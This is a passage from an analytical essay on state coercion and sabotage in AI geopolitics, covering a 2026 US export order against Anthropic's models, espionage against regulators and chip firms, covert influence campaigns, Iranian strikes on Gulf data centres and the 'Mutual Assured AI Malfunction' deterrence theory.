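Nayara said Microsoft had cut it off from its own data without notice, even though it had paid for its licences. It also argued that no American or Indian law required the suspension. It moved its email to an Indian provider and went to the Delhi High Court on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later and said it was talking to the EU about keeping them running.

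The outage lasted eight days and disrupted the company's offices, but the refinery kept running. A manufacturer that had handed its production planning to the same supplier's cloud would have fared much worse. Like the companies that dropped judges of the International Criminal Court as customers, Microsoft seems to have gone further than it had to. The pressure came from the EU this time, and it reached a company in Gujarat through an American supplier that also does business in Europe.

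### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted organisations, which use it to protect software as part of a programme called Project Glasswing.

The US government already had a say in which foreign governments could use an earlier Mythos model. In early June, Quartz (2026) reported that senior European Commission officials had travelled to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access, and that the company wanted US approval before granting it. The US government had also blocked at least some of Anthropic's earlier attempts to add users.

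At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the letter required Anthropic to have a licence to provide either model to any place outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it, with penalties for violations. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the requirement covered its own foreign employees.

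The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the organisations that lost access without notice. ENISA had become the first EU body to get a Mythos model at the start of that month, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*.

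Commerce restored access in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of American companies and government agencies. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the new letter, which also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order, but Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other American and foreign partners.

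In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious security problems quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It also tightened Fable 5's safeguards and acknowledged that they would now block harmless requests from programmers more often. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks".

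### The disputed reason for the order

The government's stated reason was that another company had found a way round the safeguards. That company was Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

Officials said that Anthropic had left them no choice. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked the company to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused (summarised in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior White House official told *Politico* that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours" (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

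Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow, that other public models could already do the same things, and that the letter had given no details of the security concern. Nearly 80 cybersecurity specialists asked the government to reverse the order, arguing that it took good tools away from defenders. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) later reported more than 170 signatories.

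The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reported another explanation, that the government acted after suspicions arose that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) cautions that this account had a single source, and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter. Even if the account were true, an order against every foreigner would have been a very broad response to access by one group.

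Some people suspected the administration was punishing Anthropic again, after the Pentagon dispute. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' similarly capable models. But officials negotiated with Anthropic daily and lifted the controls within three weeks, which suggests they wanted the models back in use.

Kessler told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own risk assessment, not on a phone call. But he would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing institute, makes such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says the institute later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. The government has not published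 its assessment, so outsiders cannot tell how great the danger was.

Hoefer describes two standards a government could use in such a case. It could restrict a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence relies on the first standard. The second is easier to apply and lets officials act before harm occurs, but it could cover almost every leading model.

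### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS immediately tell a single company that it needs a licence, without publishing a rule. BIS had used such letters for chips. Rozenshtein considers this the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Kessler said other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and did not need to.

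When controlled technology is "released" to a foreigner on American soil, US rules treat it as an export to that person's home country. Fable 5 users send questions and get answers, but they never receive the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that someone else would need to run a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this access as a release, since BIS has traditionally regarded cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

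The government could reply that foreign developers can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, so access may eventually give away part of the technology. It could also reply that an individual answer might contain controlled information, for example about tools for a cyberattack, but this argument supports a ban on certain answers better than a ban on all use by foreigners. Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which implies that many legislators doubted whether the existing law was enough.

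Commerce added to the confusion by citing a rule on military intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, while applying the ban to citizens of every country. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent. The November rule on rented chips largely avoids the problem because its licences apply to physical processors.

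### How Europe and other allies responded

On 14 June, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said that measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners". *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission also saw the episode as a further argument for European technological independence.

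The EU discussed the ban with the White House when a senior European policymaker visited Washington in the week of 22 June. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said she had also raised it with the Trump administration, according to PYMNTS. The EU did not threaten to retaliate. Britain asked for an exemption, and the White House said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web.

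French President Emmanuel Macron had already said on 17 June, in the week of the G7 summit in France, that he would not buy models from companies whose service could be switched off overnight, DW reported. That threat would be hard to carry out because Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75% for the United States, according to an estimate by Clemens Fuest, who heads Germany's ifo Institute. European governments can finance data centres and their own model developers, but those take years to build, whereas the ban lasted less than three weeks.

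### Coercion of Anthropic, and a warning to everyone else

Going by the officials' own account, Washington coerced Anthropic. They asked the company to pause or repair a product, it refused, they imposed a penalty, and they removed the penalty after it had made changes and promises. They may have had a sound security reason, but this was still coercion. Kessler made the implications for other developers clear when he told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was referring to companies that ignore the June executive order on sharing models with the government before release, although such sharing is officially voluntary.

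On the public evidence, however, the order denied foreigners access without coercing their governments, because no known American demand on them accompanied it. The clearest evidence is the response to Britain's request for an exemption, which was an obvious opportunity to demand something in return, such as an end to the digital services tax. The White House apparently refused the request without demanding anything. A private demand could still come to light.

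It did show that such coercion is possible. One letter to one company was enough to remove a leading model from every allied country within hours, without a vote in Congress, a public hearing or a formal review by other departments. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) cites the research firm Gartner, which said that no government had previously blocked a model that customers were already using, and that it would probably happen again.

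The order of 12 June would have made a poor bargaining tool because it also hurt Americans. The letter of 26 June, which restored Mythos 5 to organisations on a list, came closer to a usable one. A government that can approve customers by name can leave out those of a country with which it has a dispute, and blocking a foreign ministry's account is much easier than checking the nationality of millions of users.

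The distrust that the first cut-off created would also make it harder for a future threat to work. Britain and the EU lost access although they had refused no demand, so they have reason to think they could lose it again however cooperative they are. In the model of threat and assurance, the episode raised the chance of punishment after compliance as well as after defiance. European officials may therefore take an American threat more seriously now but see less point in giving in to it.

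Access to new models has remained uneven. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the *Financial Times*, says that Anthropic released the model on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, although comparable American organisations had received it. British officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that the company gave no reason, and that ENISA received the older Mythos 5 the same month. There is no public evidence that Washington asked for the institute to be left out. But the institute depends on companies cooperating voluntarily, and those companies now also have to consider what their own government might do to them.

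## Spying, hacking and covert influence

Governments also act in secret against the people who regulate AI and the firms that supply it. Espionage alone is not coercion, because the spy makes no demand and a victim who doesn't know about the theft has no decision to make. But what the spy learns can make a later threat more effective.

### How a secret becomes pressure

The invented example of the AI law and the tariffs shows why negotiators guard their plans. A coercer threatened tariffs worth 10 billion euros, and the target thought the probability of facing them was 0.3 higher if it refused than if it gave in. Suppose the coercer learns from the target's private papers that the government values its law at 2 billion euros. Any threat above 2 ÷ 0.3, or about 6.7 billion euros, should then be enough. A smaller tariff costs the coercer's own importers less and is easier to believe. If the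 coercer learns instead that the government values the law at 5 billion, it knows that even the 10 billion threat will fail.

Blackmail uses secrets more directly, by threatening to publish them. It fits the definition of coercion exactly, but the blackmailer can give only a weak assurance that he will leave a victim who complies alone, since he can keep a copy and make more demands. A hidden publicity campaign works by deception instead. Legislators who wrongly believe that voters hate a policy may drop it without knowing that a foreign government wanted them to.

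The best evidence that a state had used spying to coerce would be a message in which it mentioned the stolen material and made a demand. A leak soon after the target refused a demand would also be suspicious. A negotiator's apparent knowledge of the other side's limits would be much weaker evidence, because a good analyst can often guess those limits from public statements.

### Intrusions into trade and investment bodies

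In late 2024 hackers entered the US Treasury's unclassified computer system through a contractor. Three US officials told Lyngaas that the intruders had reached the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks (*Chinese hackers breached US government office that assesses foreign investments*). SecurityWeek, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that they also targeted the sanctions office. Nextgov's *US charges 12 Chinese nationals for hacks into government systems* (2025) lists the computer of Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, as another target.

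These offices don't write AI rules, but CFIUS can stop a Chinese investor from buying into an American chip or AI company. Beijing could learn from its files which deals Washington is likely to block, and from the sanctions office's files which companies that office plans to sanction.

US officials attributed the breach to Silk Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state. The Treasury sanctioned one alleged member on 17 January 2025 and another on 5 March, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China. In March the Justice Department charged both men and ten other Chinese nationals, including police officers and employees of a private hacking company (Tucker and Kang, 2025, *12 Chinese hackers and officials charged by U.S. prosecutors*). The United States had not caught any of them, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers who targeted key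 US infrastructure charged by Justice Department*, so no trial had tested the evidence. FDD's account of the charges describes the theft and sale of data but mentions no demand on the Treasury.

In summer 2025, before US-China trade talks in Sweden, hackers impersonated John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China. Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025) lists government agencies, business groups, law firms, think tanks and at least one foreign government among the recipients. The emails asked them to comment on a draft sanctions bill, and the attachment contained spyware. Security Boulevard's *Chinese Group Accused of Using Fake U.S. Rep. Email to Spy* (2025), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says it was unclear whether any of the emails had worked. Moolenaar's staff became suspicious when people began replying with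 questions.

The Hacker News' *China-Linked APT41 Hackers* (2025) connects the emails to APT41, a group that US prosecutors had charged before. Moolenaar said the operation was designed to steal American strategy and "leverage it" against Congress and the administration, according to SecureWorld's *China-Linked APT41 Targets U.S. Trade Policy Stakeholders in Cyber Espionage*. That motive is plausible, but he did not cite a Chinese demand that relied on stolen information. The FBI and the Capitol Police opened investigations, and the Chinese embassy denied the allegation. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) argued in a letter that the impersonation appeared to be a federal crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

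Western governments spy on regulators too. In December 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and *Der Spiegel* reported, based on documents Edward Snowden had leaked, that American and British agencies had targeted Joaquín Almunia, the EU's competition commissioner. Almunia was handling an antitrust case against Google when the reports appeared, though the documents were several years older. The US National Security Agency said that it did not pass intelligence to American companies to make them more competitive. The reported spying predates AI rules, but officials in Almunia's role now enforce the Digital Markets Act.

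Spies can also buy information from people who used to work in government. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had seized 13 websites of fake consulting firms, which it linked to Chinese intelligence. Outlook India's *The Spies In Your LinkedIn Inbox* explains that the firms paid current and former US officials for reports, which drew first on public material and later on confidential sources. CNN found more than 100 other suspicious sites. The operation was not specific to AI, but a former model tester could describe an institute's methods and unpublished concerns in a few such reports.

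### Chip firms and AI specialists

Hackers targeting the chip industry also go after people who don't design chips. *Phish and Chips*, a report by the American email security company Proofpoint, describes three Chinese state-sponsored groups that sent deceptive emails to Taiwan's semiconductor industry between March and June 2025. One group posed as a graduate student looking for work and wrote to recruiters at chip manufacturers, packaging firms and their suppliers. Another approached investment bank analysts who cover Taiwanese chip companies and may know about factory plans and orders before the public does. Proofpoint's researchers told Reuters that 15 to 20 organisations had faced attacks but would not name them, according to Taipei Times (2025).

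Proofpoint saw one group explore infected machines and install remote-control software on the ones that interested it, so at least some of the emails worked. The company does not say what the group took. It judges that the motive was "most likely espionage" and links the campaigns to China's wish to make its own chips as American and Taiwanese export controls tighten. Stolen designs would weaken American pressure on China by reducing the harm those controls do, but they would not put Taiwan under pressure to do anything.

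In May 2024 Proofpoint described a campaign against fewer than ten people, all with apparent ties to one leading American AI organisation, but did not firmly attribute it to a state. In October 2024 OpenAI said that a suspected Chinese group had sent malicious emails to its employees and that its security systems had stopped those sent to work accounts.

### The suspected spy case at Nvidia

In October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that US officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed was a large Nvidia customer, and Alice Huang had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The report, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot* by Swan, Haberman and colleagues, relies on unnamed people briefed on secret surveillance.

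US officials have stressed that investigators have not concluded she was a spy, according to Outlook India. Singapore has said it never investigated her for espionage, although it did examine suspected false declarations about Megaspeed's server purchases. China denies that she is a spy, according to Hindustan Times' *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang may have been the target of a spy* reports that US officials do not believe Huang knew of any intelligence work. Nvidia says customers like Megaspeed receive no trade secrets.

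In a hypothetical scenario described by Lau and colleagues, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang acknowledges an affair on 8 November and resigns four days later. Nvidia loses roughly $1 trillion in market value within days. The board reinstates him on 23 November after Trump and Vice President Vance press its directors.

None of these accounts reports a threat or a demand, although a blackmailer could use a secret affair. The damage came from publication, and the political effects went against China's interests. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, and more members of Congress backed adding chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill.

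House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department. In August 2025 the company directly contacted department employees who were investigating Megaspeed for possible chip smuggling, and later that year the department handed the case to the Justice Department. Nvidia says it consults officials to answer questions and ask for guidance, and a Commerce spokesman said the department followed proper procedure.

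### Covert campaigns over data centres

Most of the public evidence of covert influence on AI policy concerns American data centres. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. One group wrote posts and drew comic strips claiming that data centres raise household electricity bills, and accounts posing as Americans published them on X. The other group criticised US tariffs as an attempt to dominate technology. It appeared to belong to a network that falsely claimed hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data.

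OpenAI thinks the first group probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The second used language typical of China's police system, but OpenAI could not establish who employed it. OpenAI rated the tariff campaign Category One, the lowest of six levels on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. It said neither campaign appeared to have won much attention from real users. This low estimate is more credible because OpenAI, which builds data centres and was a target of the second campaign, had a reason to exaggerate the threat.

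In August, X found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, according to Mint's *Are Chinese bots influencing US citizens*. About 200 of them posted about AI and energy. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres was already widespread. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that August, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 12 percentage points more than in an earlier survey. The posts had too few readers to explain a change of that size.

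Similar campaigns have targeted suppliers. In 2022 a Chinese network of fake accounts attacked the Australian company Lynas over its planned rare-earth plant in Texas, and later attacked two North American rare-earth companies. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security company Mandiant judged that the network aimed to damage competitors of China's own industry. The operators of both the rare-earth and the data-centre campaigns used local worries that were partly justified.

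A Russian operation that promoted a fake research institute reached more people. The institute ranked countries by their "sovereignty" and flattered Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of 36 articles it checked on the institute's website were copied from other people's work. The operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three. It had nothing to do with AI rules, but a fake institute could just as easily publish a ranking of AI laws for lobbyists and legislators to quote.

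### Accusations that go further than the evidence

Several American politicians blame China for much of the opposition to data centres. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, called it a "Chinese psyop", according to Popular Information's *Republicans insist data center opponents are victims of a "Chinese psyop"*. The claim draws on two reports that Sam Lyman wrote for the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank. Lyman once worked for the data-centre company Riot Platforms, which also sponsored the institute's 2026 summit. Lyman himself writes that much of the opposition is "indisputably authentic".

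The security company Alethea found Russian, Chinese and Iranian accounts and media spreading criticism of American data centres. But Richards (2026) points out in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* that most of the material repeated work by American journalists and researchers. Alethea told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact". A House committee's letter to the FBI cites an estimate that opposition campaigns delayed or blocked $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia. That figure covers all opposition, so it doesn't show how much of the delay foreign accounts caused.

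An accusation of foreign influence can itself put pressure on local opponents of a data centre. After protests against a planned data centre in Utah, its lead investor, Kevin O'Leary, claimed to have irrefutable evidence that the organisers were Chinese proxies. He later said he had none, and now faces a defamation suit. *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reports that Moolenaar and another House Republican, Jason Smith, accuse the Chinese Communist Party of using tax-exempt groups to campaign against data centres, and want the tax authority to investigate. If a foreign government secretly pays such a group, voters should know, even if the group is right about electricity bills. But a tax inquiry based only on a group's opinions would punish it for taking part in a public debate.

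The same standard should apply to hidden money from American companies. In both cases the important facts are who paid, whether the audience knew, how many people the campaign reached and whether it changed a decision. One well-documented domestic case concerned net neutrality, not AI. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that large broadband companies had secretly funded a $4.2 million campaign that sent more than 8.5 million fake comments to federal regulators in 2017, many in the names of real people. The attorney general found no evidence that the companies knew of the fraud. A college student on the other side of the debate submitted another 7.7 million fake comments. The regulators repealed the net neutrality rules, but they had proposed to do so before most of the comments arrived, so the campaign may have changed little.

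### Why attribution is slow and uneven

Investigators usually start with technical traces, which identify a tool more easily than its user. One of the Taiwan campaigns used malicious software that Proofpoint had previously seen only from APT41. The company still treated the attackers as a separate group, because other details differed and Chinese hacking groups often share tools. When investigators identify a contractor, they still have to find out who hired it. A government may have intercepted messages that would show who did, but publishing them can reveal how it got them.

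Public reports miss many cases, partly because victims have reasons to keep quiet and a government may too. Trump learned of the intelligence on Alice Huang about a year before the public did and chose not to act on it. He was wary of disrupting Nvidia's chip sales and trade relations with China, according to Swan and colleagues. Investigators also see only part of the activity. Proofpoint, for example, specialises in email, but many established Chinese groups now break in by other routes.

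The same reports can make influence campaigns look more important than they are. Fake accounts are easy to count, but it is much harder to show that they changed anyone's mind. Many of the organisations that count them also sell security services or own the platforms involved. DiResta (2026) argues in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that the United States has dismantled much of its ability to detect these operations, including a State Department centre. She helped run one of the research projects that Republicans accused of censorship, so she has a stake in the argument. But with fewer public investigators, outsiders have to rely more on what companies choose to publish.

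Better sharing of evidence would help with some of this. Gekker and colleagues asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for AI security. The leaders ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance, after a strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI.

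## Attacks on data centres and deterrence by sabotage

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran has since threatened other American technology companies by name. The strikes provide some of the first practical evidence on a theory, published a year earlier, that countries will hold back each other's AI programmes by threatening to sabotage them.

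### The damage and the recovery

Amazon's cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into *availability zones* with separate power and cooling, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. In its first notice, which 404 Media quotes, AWS said only that "objects" had struck a zone in the UAE and started a fire, and that the fire department had cut the power. The next day it blamed drones, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that water from the firefighting did further damage.

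Amazon soon lengthened its repair estimates. On 2 March it expected to need at least a day to restore power and connections in Bahrain, according to its notices as copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that within hours Amazon was warning of a "prolonged" recovery. By 30 April it expected repairs to take several months, according to *Impaired Cluster Operations*, a status page from MongoDB, a database company that uses Amazon's servers.

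On 15 September Amazon said it could not recover data and systems that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and was more than Amazon's backup design could withstand. Help Net Security dates the failure of the second Bahrain zone to April, but a customer's log, Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), records trouble there on 23 March.

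In the first days after the attacks, banking apps, financial platforms and corporate services stopped working while Amazon helped clients copy their data abroad. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a reprint from the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that more than six months later over 130 services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain. Amazon had restored five in each country. Most customers had moved to other regions by September.

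On 21 July Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) said it had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Nobody had independently verified the claim when Altawell (2026) reported it in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*. Amazon's Bahrain region was already offline, so it is hard to tell what a further strike would have added.

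### What changed in the Gulf's AI plans

EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in October that analysts saw no broad halt to construction across more than $100 billion of major AI projects, although insurance costs had risen sharply and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had delayed some supplies. The data-centre arm of G42, the Emirati AI company, still expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts of its Abu Dhabi campus by the end of the year. The US government had eased G42's access to American chips in July.

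New commitments are a better measure of investors' confidence than continued construction, because a company that has half-built a data centre has a strong reason to finish it. In September Microsoft announced plans to invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030, but only $2 billion of that was new. Tahir Gok, a consultant on the region's data centres, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about further investment. He also warned against treating the war as the main influence on the Gulf's AI prospects, since companies don't yet know whether the region's data centres will attract enough customers.

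OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of the five-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus, but by September it had not signed a lease, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report. G42 is still building, so the Iranian news agency ABNA exaggerates when it says in *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu* that the project has stopped completely.

The clearest changes are in the UAE's building plans. According to EnterpriseAM, which cites Reuters, the government is considering spreading the later phases of the campus across the country instead of building it all on one 26-square-kilometre site. Officials have also raised the idea of underground data centres and nearby drone defences. Each gigawatt of AI capacity already costs at least $50 billion, and these protections would make the Gulf's offer of cheap energy and easy construction less attractive. The UAE has also let some organisations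 move data abroad despite its strict rules on keeping data in the country. Iran had not asked for that change, and the rules concern data in general, not AI.

### Damage in war and threats with a demand

The March strikes were acts of war, and Iran is not known to have made any demands about AI with them. Iran said it had targeted Amazon sites that supported American military activity, according to ABNA. Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026), citing Iranian media, reports that the July attack was retaliation for an American strike on a nuclear power project. Iran may have hoped the damage would make its enemies stop fighting, but Bahrain could not have protected its cloud services by changing its AI policy.

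In late March the IRGC published a list of 18 companies that it might attack, including G42 and American firms such as Microsoft, Oracle, Alphabet and Nvidia. It accused the American companies of contributing to the attacks on Iran. The accusation implied a demand to stop helping the American and Israeli armed forces, but a company could hardly tell which contracts it would have to cancel to be safe.

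A threat in October came much closer to coercion of a national AI programme. Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, told governments, funds and firms in the region to give no "finance, equity, land, and energy" to AI or data companies that help Iran's enemies. "Assist them and face our enforcement," he wrote. He said Iran was creating a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish those who cooperated with such companies.

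Gulf governments have good reason to believe the threat, but much less reason to believe that giving in would protect them. Iran launched more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE during the war, and it attacked Gulf states because they host American bases. Expelling Microsoft would not remove those bases, so in the model of threat and assurance, the chance of harm is close to the same whether a government complies or refuses.

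The concession would also be very expensive. The Emirati investment fund MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and nearly all the Gulf's advanced chips come from American companies, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). No Gulf government is known to have complied. In October the UAE's ambassador in Washington wrote that his country's major investments were moving forward.

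Damage can still influence investors who have received no demand. In the *Wall Street Journal* report, Doug Madory, an internet analyst, compared the data centres to ships in the Strait of Hormuz: "if you hit two, you scare the others off". The continued construction suggests he overstated the effect, at least for projects already under way.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicted that powerful states would threaten one another's AI projects to prevent any of them from gaining dominance. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper named this standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

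They define *superintelligence* as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that if one country races to build it and loses control, every country is in danger. If that country keeps control, it may gain weapons and economic power that leave its rivals at its mercy. Both outcomes threaten its rivals, so they will try to disable the project before it succeeds. A government that expects this has little reason to start the race.

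Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

- Espionage, to learn what a rival is building.
- Covert sabotage, which makes a project fail or perform poorly without revealing who was responsible.
- Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
- Physical attacks on the same targets, which they think will probably be unnecessary.
- Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

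MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence only loosely. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but a state under MAIM would have to attack a country that has not attacked anyone. MAIM also relies partly on brute force, because a successful attack stops a project whether or not the other government gives in. The deterrent works only if each side can see the other's progress, do enough damage to stop it, agree with the other on what would trigger an attack, and keep an attack from growing into a war.

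### Seeing a rival's progress

Hendrycks and colleagues think that most AI companies are easy to spy on. Large data centres are also hard to hide from satellites. But satellites can't show what the chips inside are doing, and a country could get far ahead by finding a better training method, without building any new data centres.

They answer that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. They compare these to the unarmed flights that the Open Skies Treaty allowed over other countries to check for hidden deployments. Since a human inspector might learn secrets, they also suggest that AI systems could one day inspect code on site and report only whether a project complies, though they call this idea speculative.

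Iran's nuclear programme suggests that carrying out the threat can have the opposite effect. American and Israeli strikes did damage, but outsiders now know less about what remains. The New Arab's *US says thwarted Iranian drone attack on Bahrain* notes that international inspectors have not visited an underground enrichment plant in Isfahan since the first strikes in June 2025.

Secrecy also causes problems for the attacker. Covert sabotage can delay a project, but a government that blames a failed training run on its own engineers has no reason to be deterred. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that for deterrence to work, each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge. A state therefore has to reveal an ability it would prefer to use in secret, and its rivals may use the warning to fix the vulnerabilities it relies on.

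### Doing enough damage

The Gulf strikes support the claim that ordinary data centres are easy to break. Iran, a country far weaker than the United States or China, disabled parts of two cloud regions for more than six months. AI data centres tend to be larger than the sites Iran hit. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who argued before the war against building them in the Gulf, calls them "soft targets" that appear on Google Maps.

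Damage to buildings does not necessarily end an AI project, however. Most of Amazon's customers recovered by restoring or copying their data elsewhere. An AI developer with a copy of its model in another country would similarly lose computing power and time but would still have the model.

Developers could also protect their projects by dispersing them or building them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that building underground would work. They estimate that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and push total costs into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The site would be hard to cool and expand, and it would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. A rival could sabotage it during construction or threaten a different target.

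These objections are weaker against dispersal, which the UAE is considering. If a developer can train a model across 20 ordinary sites, an attacker has to hit many of them, and a larger attack looks more like the start of a war. Hacking could still reach several sites at once. The effect of dispersal depends partly on how well distant data centres can work together, and on whether they share software that one attack could disable.

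Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that deterrence by sabotage would also require security at the leading AI projects to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. Any government would find it hard to keep its companies within such a narrow range, especially because better security against thieves also keeps out foreign spies.

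### Agreeing on the line

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave everyday AI services alone and threaten only projects that could upset the balance of power. They worry most about an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. But the same chips can serve customers and run this research. A company may also hand over its research to AI gradually, so a recursion may have no clear starting date.

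Under MAIM, a state can expect an attack if any rival considers its project an unacceptable risk, so the most fearful or least well-informed rival sets the limit. A government that wanted to stay within that limit would have to guess what the rival fears. The rival might prefer not to say, because announcing an exact limit would let the government safely build right up to it. Inspections would help, but inspectors also need a definition of what they are looking for.

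Ghalibaf's threat is similarly vague. He did not say what counts as aiding an invasion, so a Gulf fund cannot tell whether selling its shares in one American developer would be enough.

### Avoiding a war

If an AI project will soon be too well protected to stop, its rivals have a reason to attack early. In this invented example, a government thinks a rival's project has a 20% chance of leading to domination, which it counts as a loss of 100. An attack today would have an 80% chance of stopping the project. In two years, after the rival has fortified its sites, the chance would be only 40%. Let *C* be the government's loss from attacking, including any retaliation.

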